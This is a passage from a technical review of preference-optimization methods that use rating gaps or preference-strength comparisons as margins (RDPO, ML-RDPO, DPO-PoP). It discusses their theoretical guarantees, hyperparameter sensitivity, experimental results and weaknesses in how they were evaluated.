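The second term alone is an earlier method called Distilled DPO, and Whitfill and Slocum used the same squared error with stated amounts of money. Because the two terms are separate, the loss can omit the second one for pairs without ratings. RDPO would first need a model to predict the missing ratings.

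RDPO and ML-RDPO respond differently when a pair has the right label but swapped ratings, which turn a gap of 3 into −3. With β = β_1, RDPO's pull at a score gap of zero drops from 0.95 to 0.05, so the pair has little effect. ML-RDPO instead trains the policy toward the reversed gap. If the label is also wrong, both methods pull strongly in the wrong direction.

### When ratings speed up learning

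For DPO, the best known guarantees limit how far the learned policy falls short of the best one by a multiple of √E, where

E is proportional to R² × e^(4R)/N

N is the number of pairs and R is the largest possible true score. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies E by about 27,000. The exponential arises because large gaps are hard to measure from choices, whereas a rating can record them directly.

Viano and colleagues proved that RDPO's guarantee replaces the term E in DPO's guarantee with the smaller of E and the ratings' average squared error. RDPO therefore learns faster when that error is below E, and otherwise has the same guarantee as DPO. This result requires setting β_1 according to the size of the ratings' error, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true scores. If the ratings contain a fixed error, the advantage disappears even with a good β_1, because E eventually shrinks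 below that error as the dataset grows.

ML-RDPO has a stronger guarantee but requires a stronger assumption. Its bound replaces the exponential factor with R² + V, so even noisy ratings can help as long as their errors average out to zero. A judge that consistently overrates long answers would violate this assumption. The proof also requires the rating and the choice to be independent for any given pair of responses. The experiments use UltraFeedback, which breaks that condition because the same ratings determine both the preferred response and the gap.

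Both theorems assume that the Bradley-Terry score gap is the true gap. In the typo example, a rating gap of 0.5 therefore counts as an error even if it accurately reflects how little people care about the difference. The proofs show that ratings can help a policy learn Bradley-Terry gaps from fewer pairs, but not that ratings correct those gaps to reflect how much people care.

### Experiments with rating gaps

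The team trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best in two, and RPO, an earlier method that also matches predicted probabilities to rating gaps, was best in one. DPO, IPO, SimPO and Distilled DPO were not best in any.

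The results depended heavily on the constants. The team tuned them on AlpacaEval with Zephyr:

| RDPO | Win rate | ML-RDPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_1 = 1 | 11.7% | V = 1 | 2.4% |
| β_1 = 1/10 | 23.4% | V = 1/10 | 17.7% |
| β_1 = 1/40 | 17.8% | V = 1/50 | 19.1% |
| β_1 = 1/100 | 16.0% | V = 1/100 | 23.5% |
| β_1 = 1/125 | 15.2% | V = 1/200 | 19.6% |

Zephyr scored 15.1% before this training. (The opponent was presumably GPT-4. The paper labels these as win rates against the starting model, but a model should win about half the time against itself.) At β_1 = 1, the margin is only a tenth of the rating gap, so the loss is close to ordinary DPO, and the model got worse. The DPO baseline may therefore not have had suitable settings. The team tried five values of each new constant but mostly kept the standard β and learning rate for DPO. For Zephyr, it also chose the constants using one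 of the benchmarks it later reported.

Comparing ML-RDPO with Distilled DPO raises a similar doubt. At its best setting, V = 1/100, ML-RDPO is almost the same as Distilled DPO, because the gradient of its rating term is 200 times as large as that of its DPO term when the rating gap is 1 and the score gap is 0. The order of the responses can't explain the difference in their results, since the sign of the rating gap already gives that order. The learning rate might, because Distilled DPO used a tenth of ML-RDPO's rate.

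To test robustness, the team swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs and left the labels unchanged. RDPO's win rate hardly changed with β_1 = 1/10 but fell quickly with β_1 = 1/40. This may be because, when a gap of 3 is swapped, the loss barely penalizes the policy for reversing the pair's order until the score gap reaches about −3 with β_1 = 1/10 and −12 with β_1 = 1/40. The larger β_1 also did better when the team added random noise to the ratings. Neither test covers the more damaging error in which one bad rating produces both a wrong label and a large gap.

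Two further experiments support the use of ratings. In the first, ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral when only half the pairs had ratings. In the second, the team trained SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this time retuning the baselines. RDPO beat the starting model in over 90% of comparisons at all three sizes and was clearly the best method at the largest size.

### Margins from comparing two preferences

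Chittepu and colleagues get their margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the policy's current gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

If the weaker pair has a gap Δ_weak of 2, the stronger pair gets a margin of 2. The team treats Δ_weak as a constant during training, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss was unstable without these precautions.

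The comparisons came from either random or iterative sampling. Random sampling pairs preferences at random. With twice as many comparisons as preferences, each preference appears in four comparisons on average, but the policy trains on it only when it is the stronger of the two. The strongest preferences get about four updates each, average ones two, and near-ties almost none. Iterative sampling matches every preference with two weaker ones, so every preference gets the same number of updates.

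The first experiment used the differences between UltraFeedback ratings to decide which preference was stronger. The table shows averages over six training runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Correlation is between the model's score gaps and the rating differences, and a reward model called UltraRM judged the win rates against DPO:

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
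|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | n/a | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Graded margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Graded weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The experiment compares a fixed margin with a graded one, which *Llama 2* did not do. The fixed margin left accuracy and correlation unchanged, while the graded margin improved both and won more often. The two margins also differed in average size, so the test is not perfect, but it is good evidence that the grades themselves helped. The weighted loss, which did best for reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, improved generated text the least.

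Higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better text. Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over DPO, but its policy wrote worse answers than the one trained with random sampling, which was no more accurate than DPO. Iterative sampling ranked more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones. Its accuracy didn't depend on the judgments of strength. When the team replaced them with coin flips, accuracy rose slightly, while win rates and correlations fell.

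A more realistic test used 5,000 pairs and had GPT-4.1 judge which preference was stronger. DPO-PoP with random sampling beat DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, and the graded margin beat it in 56.9%. Accuracy and RewardBench scores hardly differed from DPO's. People supplied none of the judgments.

Extra training may explain part of these gains, because DPO-PoP takes two steps for each step of the other methods. To check this on the full dataset, the team trained the other methods for twice as long, and none reached 62.4%. They report no such check for the smaller datasets, where more training is more likely to help. With 7,500 pairs, the graded margin won 60% of comparisons with DPO. DPO-PoP with random sampling won 77% when it took four or eight times as many steps as the graded margin, but 57% when it took the same number.

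### The distance or the scorer?

The evidence looks different when arranged by where the distance came from:

| Source of the distance | Method and data | Result compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | ODPO, summaries | Won 48 to 62% |
| People's votes | MMPO, SHP, 7 billion parameters | MT-bench 7.23 against 6.49 |
| Classifier | ODPO, toxicity, smaller datasets | Toxicity almost halved, against little change |
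| Reward model trained on the same choices | MADPO, summaries | Lead of 31 to 35 points |
| Language model's ratings | MMPO, UltraFeedback, 7 billion parameters | MT-bench 7.53 against 7.40 |
| Language model's ratings | Graded margin, UltraFeedback | Won 61.3% |
| Language model's comparisons of preferences | DPO-PoP, 5,000 pairs | Won 62.2% |

Most of the positive results rely on automatic scorers, so the policy may benefit from access to a stronger model rather than from the distance itself. In UltraFeedback, plain DPO already learns the order that the language model assigned, so it uses the same scorer as the graded methods. The graded methods get more information from each rating. This helps if the ratings are good, but it also trains the policy to match the scorer's preferences more closely.

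The results depend heavily on which model judges the responses. ODPO evaluated its policies with the same classifiers that had helped train them, and UltraRM was trained on the UltraFeedback ratings. Chittepu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with an independent reward model as the judge. The graded margin won 62.8% of comparisons with DPO, the fixed margin 59.4% and DPO-PoP with random sampling 64.3%. The graded margin's lead over the fixed one shrank from 6.4 points to 3.4, so about half of the original lead may have reflected how UltraRM scores responses, although this was a single training run.

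Reddit votes avoid the problem because they came from people, while GPT-4 judged the results. They also produced a larger gain than GPT-4's own ratings. But a vote count combines many readers' opinions, and filtering by it gave most of the same improvement with ordinary DPO. MADPO's gain likewise came largely from reducing the influence of doubtful labels. A developer who already has a scorer could test, with little extra work, whether the sizes of the distances matter by using the distances only as a filter, then shuffling them among the remaining pairs without changing the labels. If a graded loss did equally well with the shuffled distances, their sizes would not explain the gain.
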